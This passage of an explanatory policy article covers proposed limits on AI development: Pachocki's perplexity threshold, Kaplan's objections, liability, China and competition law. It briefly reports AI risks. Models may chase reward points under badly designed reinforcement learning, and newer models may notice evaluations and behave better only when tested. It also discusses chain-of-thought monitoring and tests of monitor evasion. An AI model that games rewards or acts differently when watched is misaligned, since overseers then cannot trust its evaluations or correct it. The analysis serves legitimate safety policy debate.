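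Sanders also objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", but he wants a stricter law, while Le Pogam distrusts the regulator. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Casar answered Amodei's essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Amodei also asks for a binding law, so their disagreement is about how much it should forbid.

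Another view is that existing law is enough. David Sacks's reply to Amodei's September essay, discussed in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, looked to product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. A lawsuit can compensate people after an accident, but it can't do much about a disaster that kills the plaintiffs or costs more than the company is worth.

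China is a problem for the waiting period too. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers didn't wait, and each wait delayed the Americans by its full length, two or three waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei proposes slowing China down by other means, including chip export controls and limits on renting chips abroad, so the plan depends on those other narrow controls working.

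### Limits measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published at the end of November, Pachocki proposed a measurement that developers already make. A language model goes through pretraining first, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then test it on text it hasn't seen. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so a lower number is better. Pachocki gives its logarithm:

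log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. If a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first an 80% chance and the second 20%, the logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61, and their average with the sign reversed is 0.92. That is close to GPT-4's score on the text OpenAI uses, a private collection of its own code.

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, which is usual, its figures translate into these typical probabilities (the geometric mean) for the correct token:

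| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not reached; "transformative" abilities expected |

Scores barely change while abilities change enormously, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain score until they can do something specific to keep AI under control. His example is finding a successor to today's method of monitoring models, which is to read their written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next score.

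He worries most that AI will soon find much better pretraining methods, perhaps as early as 2027. A limit on computation wouldn't catch such a discovery, but a limit on perplexity would, because the better model would predict text better however it was trained. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and who, speaking personally, called the perplexity limit "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers can also track perplexity during training, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit, whereas a test of the finished model would tell them only afterwards.

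Comparing companies is harder. They train on different data, and a model trained on a lot of code will predict code better. They also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total score of 200. One divides the page into 250 tokens and averages 0.8 per token, while the other uses 200 longer tokens and averages 1.0. A limit of 0.9 would stop only the first. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this problem, but the companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's codebase can't be that text, since its competitors can't see it.

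### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published the equivalent figures for Claude and argued that they make a poor speed limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming and they reward it for succeeding. This can make the model far more capable without changing its pretraining score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's own models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

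| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Pachocki had listed this weakness, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, but it is a large one. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's level, most of the progress up to late 2025 could have happened anyway.

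Kaplan also thinks companies would game the limit. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For instance, a company could leave code out of pretraining so that the model scores badly on a test made of code, then teach it to program afterward.

He also worries that if the limit keeps developers from improving pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points or pursue goals nobody intended. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for its much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that newer models are better at noticing when somebody is testing them, which complicates the comparison because they may behave better only in tests.

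His objections apply more strongly to a limit on perplexity alone than to Pachocki's proposal, which mentions "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would combine capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of AI's contribution to research, and resident auditors. He would also have companies wait before using a frontier model to develop its successor. This combination would be harder to game, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that tracking AI's contribution would be slow and imprecise.

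A limit shared by AI companies also has to be legal. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between them are "legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back better products, so OpenAI and Anthropic might need the government's permission even for a limit both wanted.
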